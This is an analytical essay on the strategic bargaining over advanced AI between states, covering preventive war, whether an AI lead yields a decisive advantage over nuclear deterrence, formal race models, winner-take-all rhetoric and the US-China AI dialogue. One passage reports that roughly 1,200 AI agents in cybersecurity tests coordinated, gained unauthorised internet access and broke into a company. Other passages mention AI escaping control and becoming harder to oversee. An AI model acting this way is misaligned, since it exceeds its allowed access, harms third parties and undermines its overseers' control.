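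A deliberate major war between nuclear powers over AI seems unlikely while its benefits are speculative and its success is doubtful. Sabotage seems considerably more likely because it is cheaper and easier to deny, but it could still escalate.

### A costly peace

Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, suggest that a rising state can also avoid preventive war by keeping the prize small until it has become strong. Their model concerns trade between a rising and a declining power, and by "war" they mainly mean a trade war. Trade barriers reduce the income the two states share. The rising state can remove them but may choose not to, because the declining state has less reason to fight over a smaller market.

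Suppose in the running example that barriers halve the yearly income to 0.5, and that a war would leave them in place permanently. The winner would then get a stream worth only 5, so war today is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 to B. If B keeps the peace, A will remove the barriers next year, once its chance of winning has reached 0.95. A can leave B this year's 0.5 plus 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.85 in total. B therefore prefers peace, even though the shift in power is as large as before. The barriers waste 0.5, which is less than the 2 that war would have wasted without them.

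However, B gets at most 1.85 from this peace, while it would have got 4 by fighting over the full income. The barriers make war less attractive to B without making peace better. The rising state must also want the arrangement. Liu and Wen find that if the cost of war is low enough, the rising state will remove the barriers and accept the war that follows.

Liu and Wen apply the model to the United States and China. Trade between the two grew peacefully from 1972 while substantial barriers remained. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the barriers fell, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. This sequence fits the model, but Liu and Wen also say that China was rising faster after 2001 and that conflict with it had become less damaging to the United States than during the Cold War. Either change could have produced the trade war even if the barriers had not fallen.

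The idea applies only partly to AI. A leading state could delay the most profitable uses of AI so that a rival had less wealth to fight for. This would do little to reassure a rival that feared invasion or domination, because it would be fighting for its safety, which the delay would not make less valuable.

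## Whether a lead in advanced AI is a prize only one state can hold

People who expect the winner of an AI race to take everything are making four claims at once:

1. A small lead grows, because AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leading state turns its better AI into usable military power before its rivals catch up.
3. That power defeats a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
4. The resulting position lasts.

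If all four claims are true, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and its rivals have almost nothing to bargain with. If any of them is false, the leader may still be richer and stronger than everyone else, but some other states keep things it can't take. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about a 24% chance.

### How a small lead could grow

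AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect companies' published figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At Anthropic, the share of approved code that came from AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

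These are a company's own figures, and they measure the share of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, faster coding helps them only a little. The figures also don't compare one developer with another. A follower can automate its research too, so automation widens a lead only if the leader has better systems for it. The leader plausibly does, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else can.

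Whether the lead then grows depends on the shape of the growth curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation for AI that improves itself, where A is the system's capability and k and r are constants:

- rate of progress = k × A^r

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months later. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and the leader stays ahead by the same factor. If r is less than 1, the factor shrinks towards 1 and the lead gradually stops mattering. If r is more than 1, the factor grows. With r = 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve becomes vertical. When the leader has 12 months left, the rival has 15, so the leader is 1.25 times as capable. The leader is twice as capable when it has 3 months left, and four times as capable when it has 1.

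Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach the vertical part of the curve, since some limit would stop it first. He also argues that such a curve is harder to get than recent models imply. The time each AI system takes to help produce a better one would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If it stays at three months, the curve never becomes vertical, no matter how large each improvement is.

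This makes the most extreme leads less likely, but it doesn't stop a lead from compounding. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, and a three-month lead would still widen under such growth. He warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But in an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

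The available data point slightly the other way. Chan and colleagues use a quantity similar to r, with the same threshold of 1, and cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If it stayed in that range after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal up to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

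Chan and his co-authors, who include staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. They list several possible obstacles, including training runs that can take three months or more and a shortage of computing power for experiments. With runs of that length, a rival three months behind would be roughly one training run behind. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion, but are probably approaching it. It is reasonable to take compounding seriously, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

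### Whether rivals catch up in time

In the example with r = 2, the leader's advantage rises from 1.25 times to four times, but the rival still reaches every level of capability three months after the leader does. A rival that needs only a certain level of AI to protect itself, such as enough to find the flaws in its own military networks, therefore gets it three months late, however far ahead the leader is by then. To win outright, the leader has to do something decisive in those three months or find a way to slow the rival down. A rival with much less computing power would also fall further behind in time.

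A three-month lead in AI is very short by military standards. In his essay for the 2025 collection on the AGI race, Fearon imagines an AI system with a brilliant design for a drone swarm. Somebody still has to build the factories, set up the production lines and train people to use the weapons, which takes thousands of small decisions by people and organisations that want different things. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state best reorganises its arms industry, which may not be the state with the best AI. If a new weapon takes three years to produce in quantity and a rival is six months behind in AI, the rival can start its own programme long before the leader's weapons are ready.

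Software can be produced without a factory, and Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated with each other, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the company Hugging Face. The agents did this without anyone first converting their capability into a weapon. But breaking into a company is much easier than disabling a nuclear force, and Chan and colleagues think cyber defences might improve as fast as cyber attacks, since both are mostly digital.

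A rival can also catch up by copying. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that a lagging developer might benefit from the leader's efforts. They cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on putting models to use. If so, the country behind in research could be ahead in applying it. A leader could counter this by keeping its best systems secret, but it would give up much of the income from selling access to them.

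### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

The claim about nuclear weapons is the hardest of the four to defend. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy a rival's cities without first defeating its army. To remove that ability, the rival would need either a first strike that eliminated all of the state's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks advanced AI is unlikely to provide either.

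A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independent of the others. The attacker then has only about a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

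The attacker would also have no good way to check those percentages. It can't rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force, so it would depend on simulations full of untested assumptions. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI system could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of sensors, missiles and people all have to perform as planned.

The defender can make its weapons harder to target fairly cheaply. If it has 100 weapons and builds nine decoys for each, the attacker faces 1,000 targets. The defender's missiles can also change course at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Fearon draws on work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer.

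If missile defences became very good, a state could deliver its weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's cities as traffickers smuggle drugs, hide them on the seabed or in remote orbits, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

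Some replies to Fearon concern detection. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, the weapons states rely on to survive a first strike. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, states could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. But the submarines would have much less space to hide in a lake than in an ocean.

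Missile defence is a stronger objection than Fearon allows, because an attacker could combine it with a first strike, and neither would then have to be nearly perfect. If the strike destroyed 95 of the 100 weapons and the defences had a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining five, the attacker would have a 59% chance of escaping unharmed. The chance was 37% in the earlier example, even though each weapon was less likely to survive the strike. The attacker would still have a 41% chance of losing at least one city, which few leaders would accept unless they were desperate.

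An attack on command systems might disable all 100 weapons at once if AI found one flaw in the network through which a government orders retaliation. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these networks more thoroughly from the outside world and use secret codes printed on paper. He adds that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. This seems right, but a few hours of paralysis would make a conventional strike much easier.

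Fearon admits that he has no answer to AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, though he considers the idea fanciful. His argument also depends on states having enough time to respond. He is writing about states with well-prepared nuclear forces, and he says the speed of countermeasures depends on politics and organisation. A state that learned of a new threat only months before it became usable might not be able to respond. Some countermeasures are also dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident, and a missile that accepts no signals after launch can't be called back.

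Even so, retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter a leader. In the earlier DSA case, A had a 0.99 chance of winning at a cost of 0.01, and would accept no less than 0.98 of the stake. Now add a 10% chance that B retaliates and destroys things worth five times as much to A as the stake. This adds 0.5 to the expected cost of war, so A would accept any share above 0.48. A first strike with a 90% chance of preventing retaliation can therefore still leave a wide bargaining range. The range would be narrower if A's leaders valued the stake as much as their cities.

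According to Fearon, a crisis between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage even if its army is weaker. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country's independence much better than they protect distant territory. States without nuclear weapons have no such protection unless an ally provides it. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and a state with a large lead in AI might win many such wars. It could gain a great deal this way and still have to bargain with another nuclear power.

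### Whether the position would last

A lead in time doesn't automatically last. Ord points out that explosive growth is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it approaches some limit. If the leader's progress flattens, a rival three months behind reaches the same level three months later. To stay ahead, the leader must use those three months to stop the rival's progress.

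Destroyed weapons and data centres can be rebuilt, so to keep its lead a state would have to occupy its rival, sabotage it repeatedly or force it to accept permanent inspections. A nuclear-armed rival could resist occupation or inspections by threatening retaliation, and might treat repeated sabotage as an act of war. Whether the lead would last therefore depends heavily on whether AI can defeat nuclear forces.

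Chan and colleagues argue that automating the work of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. This could make it harder for people at home to remove a dominant government, but it would do little to stop a foreign rival from recovering.

The leader might also fail to control its own AI, in which case no state would hold the prize. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system could end up at the top of the international order. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that a flawed system could pass its flaws on to the successors it helps to build.

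### What formal models give to second place

In many formal models of an AI race, rivals rush ahead even when all of them would be better off going slowly. This result depends heavily on what the modeller assumes the loser gets.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are each deciding when to deploy AGI. The system has value V if it works as intended, which happens with probability π. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The state that deploys first pays I and receives a share 1 − S of the value, and the other state receives S. The payoffs are:

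- First place: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second place: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe harms both states equally, so it does not affect a state's choice between going first and going second. If S is less than a half, a state prefers to go first once V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is. But going first has a positive expected value only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

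Tan sets S, the payoff for second place, at roughly zero. If I = 1, D = 10 and π = 0.8, states rush to deploy once V passes 1.25, although deployment is worth it only above 3.75. Doubling D, the harm from a catastrophe, raises the higher threshold to 6.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states rush to deploy when it isn't worth it. If second place instead gets 40% of the value and D is 10, both thresholds are 6.25 and that range disappears. Tan recommends sharing the prize for this reason.

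The choice of zero therefore matters a great deal, and Tan justifies it by assuming that the first state to have AGI would dominate the other in every domain. He also argues that, unlike in a nuclear standoff, the loser would have no credible way to strike back. Fearon disputes this. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that came second would keep its independence, which is probably the part of the prize it values most.

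The catastrophe also cancels out only because Tan assumes the rival will deploy if the first state waits. A state that expected its rival to wait too would compare deploying with nobody deploying, and the size of D would then matter a great deal.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI, but they give the other one something. Call the winner's payoff W and the runner-up's R, where R comes from adopting the technology as it spreads. Two countries that move at the same speed each have a 50% chance of winning. If only one of them accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c in added risk. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if:

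- (0.5 − x)(W − R) > c

Suppose that W is 10, x is 0.2 and c is 2. If the runner-up gets nothing, the left side is 3 and both countries race. If the runner-up gets 4, the left side falls to 1.8 and neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint. They could still race if each expected the other to, but they would no longer be forced to. The winner's payoff is 10 in both cases, so the pressure to race comes from the gap between winning and losing rather than the size of the prize. Abraham and her co-authors add that coming second might even be better than coming first, which would change the game completely.

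Models of competition between companies often make a similar assumption. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest in which every team pays for its research and the winner takes all. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, their model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. A firm that stayed out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it has little reason not to try to win.

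The result can be different when rivals have continuing profits to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. If the firms are level and not too far beyond what current safety measures can handle, both pause. If they are further beyond, both race. The model assumes that each additional step adds no more risk than the one before, which may be why firms that have already gone too far see little point in stopping.

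Sharing the prize wouldn't remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the conditions for racing into impatience, the risk that each developer imposes on others, and the contest to be first. A better payoff for second place would mainly affect the contest.

These models help work out what states would do if AI were a winner-take-all prize, but they are not evidence that it is one, because the modellers assumed the payoffs.

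### Whether both sides could be secure

Two rival states can both be safe if defending is easier than attacking, but if attacking is easier, each state's safety comes at the other's expense. In the bargaining model, this can determine whether a deal is possible. Suppose the stake is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whichever state attacks first has an 80% chance of winning the whole stake. Attacking first is then worth 0.7 to each state, and no division gives both of them that much, so they can't reach a deal. If the first attacker has only a 20% chance of winning, attacking is worth just 0.1, and both states prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. With the same losses from fighting, a deal is possible as long as the first attacker's chance of winning is below 60%.

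Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons make them easier to hit. Ukraine used drones to slow Russia's advance, and more capable AI might strengthen that effect. Cyber attacks could also discourage aggression. Attacking usually requires more complicated plans than defending, and a general has less reason to trust a complicated plan if he can't tell whether the enemy has broken into his systems.

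With biological weapons, by contrast, AI could speed up the attack more than the defence. Chan and his co-authors observe that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Fearon thinks states have some reasons not to use such weapons, including the difficulty of protecting their own populations, and he worries more about terrorists. If he is right, this threat makes both rivals less safe without giving either an advantage, and they could have a shared interest in limiting it.

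Technology that protects territory can affect a rival differently from technology that protects cities against retaliation. Better mines make an invasion harder without threatening a state that doesn't invade. A state with a missile shield, however, could attack its rival with less fear of retaliation. If only one side has a good shield, the other becomes less secure. Strong defence therefore makes both sides safer only if neither can use it to attack without consequences.

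It also matters whether both sides get the technology at about the same time. Fearon notes that a state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's communications would be much better placed to attack, at least for a while. If its rival acquired the same ability a few months later, the advantage might largely disappear. The leader could shorten that dangerous period by sharing its defensive tools early. But software that finds the flaws in a state's own networks can usually find them in a rival's as well, so sharing it would also give the rival a means of attack.

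## Whether winner-take-all language makes AI supremacy indivisible

Many politicians and company heads describe AI as a race that one country will win. Analysts dispute whether a lead would let one state take everything. Even if it wouldn't, describing AI this way could rule out sharing a lead that rivals would otherwise have been willing to share. Research on territorial disputes has found that this happened with land in some cases, where leaders argued for their claims in ways that ruled out divisions they had once been willing to accept.

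### How leaders argue themselves out of a compromise

In *Constructing Indivisibility*, the political scientist Stacie Goddard (2009) rejects two common approaches to indivisible territory. She argues that rational-choice theorists avoid the problem by reducing it to some other feature of bargaining. Powell's claim that indivisibility is a commitment problem looks like an example. Other scholars trace indivisibility to ethnic or religious attachment, but politicians also use identity strategically, so attachment alone can't determine whether people will share a place.

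Goddard's own explanation is about legitimation, meaning the reasons leaders give for why their claim is rightful. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders compete for support while bargaining over land that they could still divide.
2. Each chooses the justification that wins the most support at home or puts the most pressure on the opponent.
3. The justification appeals to some groups and alienates others, so the leader comes to depend on the groups that like it.
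4. The leader can no longer treat the opponent's claim as legitimate without contradicting the justification.
5. Both sides bring incompatible claims to the negotiations, and no division is acceptable to both.

Most of these leaders don't want an endless conflict. In a summary of the book that Duck of Minerva reprinted in *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard says they are pursuing ordinary political interests and that the lock-in is an unintended consequence.

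Ireland is one of Goddard's two main cases, and she had already applied the theory to Ulster in *Uncommon Ground* (2006). In the *Introduction* (2009) to her Irish chapters, she recounts that Daniel O'Connell campaigned for an Irish legislature in the 1830s while insisting that the Irish crown was "inseparably annexed to the crown of Great Britain". That argument left room for both sides, because Ireland could govern its domestic affairs and remain in the empire.

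Her chapter *Ulster Will Fight* (2010) describes how this room for compromise disappeared. When Liberals and Irish nationalists introduced a Home Rule Bill in April 1912, they expected it to pass easily. But British Conservatives now refused any Irish parliament that included the north. Irish nationalists regarded partition as an attack on the integrity of the nation, and Irish parties came to reject any allegiance to the Crown. Compromise proved impossible between 1912 and 1921. Goddard argues that neither identity nor interests can explain the change, since the same identities had existed when the two sides were willing to share sovereignty.

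Jerusalem followed a similar course. Israel annexed the eastern part of the city in 1967, but according to *Jerusalem, Indivisible* (2009), its leaders were still willing to divide religious, geographic and even political authority there. Politicians of the left and right gradually came to promise that Israel would keep the whole city. A 1980 law declared Jerusalem "complete and united", and settlement expanded into Arab areas. By the Camp David talks of 2000, officials looking for ways to share sovereignty had little room left to negotiate.

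Leaders can sometimes reverse the process. In *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (2009), Goddard finds growing confidence in a permanent peace in Northern Ireland from 1998 onward. By then the conflict had lasted most of a century and killed 3,624 people. If rivals took that long to escape their own rhetoric about AI, advances in the technology would probably decide the outcome before they could reach a bargain.

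Two cases can't show how often this happens, especially when both are famous failures. The review essay *Thinking Territory Politically* praises Goddard's historical detail but observes that few theorists of territory would deny that indivisibility is a political construct. The claim that rhetoric caused the deadlock is harder to establish, and in Ireland there is a competing explanation. Home Rule would have given a Dublin parliament power over Ulster's Protestants, who may have doubted any promise about how it would use that power. This would be a commitment problem that existed regardless of the rhetoric.

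Goddard's mechanism can enter the bargaining model as a penalty that leaders suffer for compromising. Suppose again that A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A's leader has told supporters that he will accept nothing less than the whole stake, and he would lose support worth 0.12 if he settled for less. He now needs a share of at least 0.62. If B's leader has made the same kind of promise and faces the same penalty, B will let A have no more than 0.58, so no division is acceptable to both. With only one of the two penalties, a deal would still be possible.

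In general, the range closes once the two penalties together exceed both sides' total losses from fighting. This assumes that a leader who fights and loses escapes the penalty because he can say he defended the claim. War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that speeches alone are unlikely to close the range. But both sides would lose much less by racing than by fighting a nuclear war, so the same speeches could more easily rule out an agreement not to race.

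### The language of one winner

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict.

The language has since become more common and more official. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay with a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". Rendall and colleagues list him among the writers who argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project did not give the United States a lasting monopoly, since the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

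By 2026 company heads and the president were making similar arguments. On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was leading China "and all others" and would continue to do so. On 8 September his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", a remark reported in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

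These statements don't all describe an indivisible stake. Bessent opposes a pause because he expects China to carry on, which is a problem of trust. If China could prove that it had stopped, his objection would be much weaker. The Center for American Progress makes a similar point, though it adds that American policy might stay the same even if China cooperated. Trump's slogan goes further because it gives second place no value. If his supporters believe it, they have no reason to accept any arrangement that might leave China ahead.

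Aschenbrenner's title comes closest to the claims Goddard studied. Saying that the free world must prevail implies that it would be wrong for the other side to win, and new evidence about the military value of AI would do little to soften that claim. A politician who only predicts that the winner will take everything can drop the prediction when the evidence changes. Most of the American statements from 2026 are about being first, not about whether China has any right to powerful AI, so they should be easier to retreat from than the claims over Ulster or Jerusalem.

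According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, Trump said at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI would bring prosperity to people around the world, but that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it. He spoke of the wealth from AI as something others could have and of control as something the United States would keep, so if rhetoric is making anything indivisible here, it is control rights.

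In Goddard's theory, the audience at home matters too. Trump made his September remarks while rejecting calls to regulate AI, and Rendall and colleagues note that his administration had promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Talk of a foreign rival helps the case against regulation whether or not the race has a single winner. It can also benefit companies, since a government that fears losing is less likely to slow them down. In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a study of technology actors as "power brokers" in the US–China "AI Race", with both phrases in quotation marks in the original. A speaker's interest in using an argument doesn't make the argument false, but it does make the speaker's use of it weaker evidence about the stakes.

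### What China says it wants

If both governments claimed the same supremacy, their positions would be incompatible in the way Goddard describes. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But the Center for American Progress says Xi Jinping has made clear his ambition for China to lead the world in AI, and that both countries are putting enormous resources into their companies.

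Xi's public language nevertheless differs from Trump's. When he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China founded in 2026, he called for openness and said that AI must always remain under human control. Around the start of September, a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) set out two principles for talks with the United States. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the second was that the United States must show that any rules would also bind its own companies.

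Distinguishing threats from competition would divide the stake, because the United States and China could keep competing over products and market share while agreeing on threats such as AI systems that escape human control. The distinction would also suit China, which could classify American restrictions on chip exports as an attempt to win a commercial contest. A country that is behind also has good reason to call for cooperation while it catches up. China's language is therefore weak evidence that it would accept second place, though it leaves more room for a division than a claim to win everything would.

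Some analysts also doubt that there is only one race. In a July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre counted five between the United States and China alone. The Center for American Progress writes of "dual" races, because companies within each country are also competing with each other. If there are several races, each country could win some of them, and leaders could claim a victory at home without denying one to the rival. But this would help little if one race decided all the others, as a race to superintelligence might.

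### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have been negotiating while making these claims. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to establish an official dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that binding agreements with real force were probably unachievable. He proposed that each country improve safety for its own reasons and tell the other what it was doing. Otherwise, he warned, each would assume that the other was sacrificing safety to win.

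At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials spoke of a dialogue on superintelligence, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement on 26 September, *The Express Tribune* reported.

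Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, which covers many things that states could treat separately. The word's use in their name for the dialogue therefore isn't evidence that they see it as a negotiation over a single prize.

Officials expected the next exchange in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

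Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, the details of the incident channel had not been settled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions one. It is unclear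 whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

Neither state had to give up any of its position in the race to make these agreements. The leaders left their dispute over advanced chips unresolved, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of those chips to China. The talks show that leaders who use the language of a race can still agree on safety, but not whether they could accept a compromise over who leads.

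A goal that leaders refuse to compromise on can also bring rivals together. In the Duck of Minerva post, Charli Carpenter gives the example of Tuzla in Bosnia, which avoided major ethnic clashes during the Yugoslav wars. Its mayor promoted the idea that residents were citizens of the same city rather than members of rival groups. Human control of AI might work in a similar way, because both governments say they want full control and neither has to take it from the other.

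### Whether the language reflects the stakes

A simpler explanation is that leaders use winner-take-all language because it is accurate. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), second place might be worth very little. Softer language would not change those stakes, and it might leave a country less prepared for losing.

The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already writing about race rhetoric in 2018, years before AI systems wrote most of the code at a leading company, so the technical case for a compounding lead is newer than the language. But leaders may have foreseen where the technology was going. A better test would be to date many politicians' statements and check whether they hardened after advances in AI or during elections and fights over regulation.

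Leaders who believe their own winner-take-all language should act on it even when that requires sacrifices. In 2026 the American government took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. It also left Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, out of the screening it applied to American ones. A government that thought everything depended on staying ahead would be unlikely to do either. This evidence isn't decisive, because a company can keep developing a model that it isn't allowed to sell, and officials may have feared the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks more than a short delay.

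Private records would be more useful than speeches. If officials told each other in confidence that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy, and planned accordingly, they probably believed the language they used in public. If they privately discussed acceptable ways to share the lead but rejected them because voters or donors would object, Goddard would have the better explanation. Historians may have to wait decades for such records.

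A serious offer of compromise would provide evidence sooner. Suppose China offered strict inspections and limits on both sides' most advanced systems, and American experts agreed that these would prevent a decisive advantage. If opposition in Washington faded as the safeguards improved, the danger of such an advantage was the main obstacle to a deal. If politicians kept rejecting the deal on the grounds that America must win, their earlier claims had probably made it hard for them to compromise. The same test would apply to Chinese leaders if the United States made the offer.

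So far, the evidence supports only part of Goddard's mechanism. Leaders and companies use the language of a race in domestic arguments, and it probably helps them. Nobody has shown that it prevents them from backing down, because neither side has offered a compromise over the lead.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. When a leader talks of winning in order to defeat regulation at home, the rival hears it too and may speed up its own programme. The first state then has more reason to fear losing.

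Winner-take-all claims could do more damage if rivals overhear them, because the risk of preventive attack depends on what leaders believe about AI. Karl Mueller stresses this in his essay for the 2025 collection on the AGI race, and the editors add that fear of a first strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike is impossible.

In the earlier example of a power shift, B's beliefs can determine whether it attacks. Attacking is worth 4 to B, while peace is worth 5.5 if A's chance of winning will rise to 0.6 and 2.35 if it will rise to 0.95. Suppose it will rise to 0.6, but B isn't sure. B attacks if it thinks a rise to 0.95 is more than about 48% likely. If boasts by A's leaders raise B's estimate of that probability from 30% to 60%, B attacks even though A's chance of winning would have risen only to 0.6.

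As before, the prospect of greater losses from war would keep the peace, but B could still act on a mistaken belief by resorting to sabotage, which would risk smaller losses. A might try to correct that belief by admitting that its own leaders had exaggerated. But a state that really was about to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to say the same thing, so B would have little reason to believe A.

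## Whether shared AI wealth can be turned into military power

A state that leads in AI could give a rival half of its AI income without handing over any models or chips. The rival would be richer, but safer only if it could turn some of the money into military strength or another form of protection.

Researchers in AI governance distinguish benefit-sharing, which spreads the gains from AI without changing relative power much, from power-sharing, which does change it. For example, paying for another country's hospitals is benefit-sharing, while giving its government a copy of the most advanced model, or a veto over how the owner uses that model, is power-sharing.

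Whether a transfer of money alters relative power depends on its size and on whether the giver can take it back. A modest grant that the giver can cancel next year is just a benefit. A very large payment that the giver can't take back also buys missiles and engineers, so it alters relative power even if nobody calls it military aid.

Rivals who want to share AI therefore face a dilemma. If B can't turn A's gifts into power, they do nothing to protect B, and A can stop giving whenever it likes. If B can, A may be funding the forces that B will later use against it. Mueller describes the same problem with technology in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. Sharing it may make a rival less suspicious, but also tends to make the rival better able to attack.

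Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it could share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to pose greater political and security difficulties than sharing with other countries.

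### An equal split that leaves one side weaker

Suppose A produces 80 a year and B produces 20. AI adds 100 a year, which they split equally, so A now has 130 and B has 70. B's share of their combined output rises from 20% to 35%. If both spend the same fraction of output on their armed forces, and a given sum buys the same military strength in each country, B's share of military strength also rises to 35%.

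Now suppose A shares the income but keeps the AI systems that make each unit of its military spending ten times as effective. A's 130 then counts as 1,300, and B's share of military strength is 70 out of 1,370, or about 5%. B is three and a half times as rich as before, but its share of military strength has fallen by about three quarters.

| Division of the AI gain | A's output | B's output | B's share of output | B's share of strength if A alone has military AI |
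|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI yet | 80 | 20 | 20% | – |
| In proportion to earlier output | 160 | 40 | 20% | 2% |
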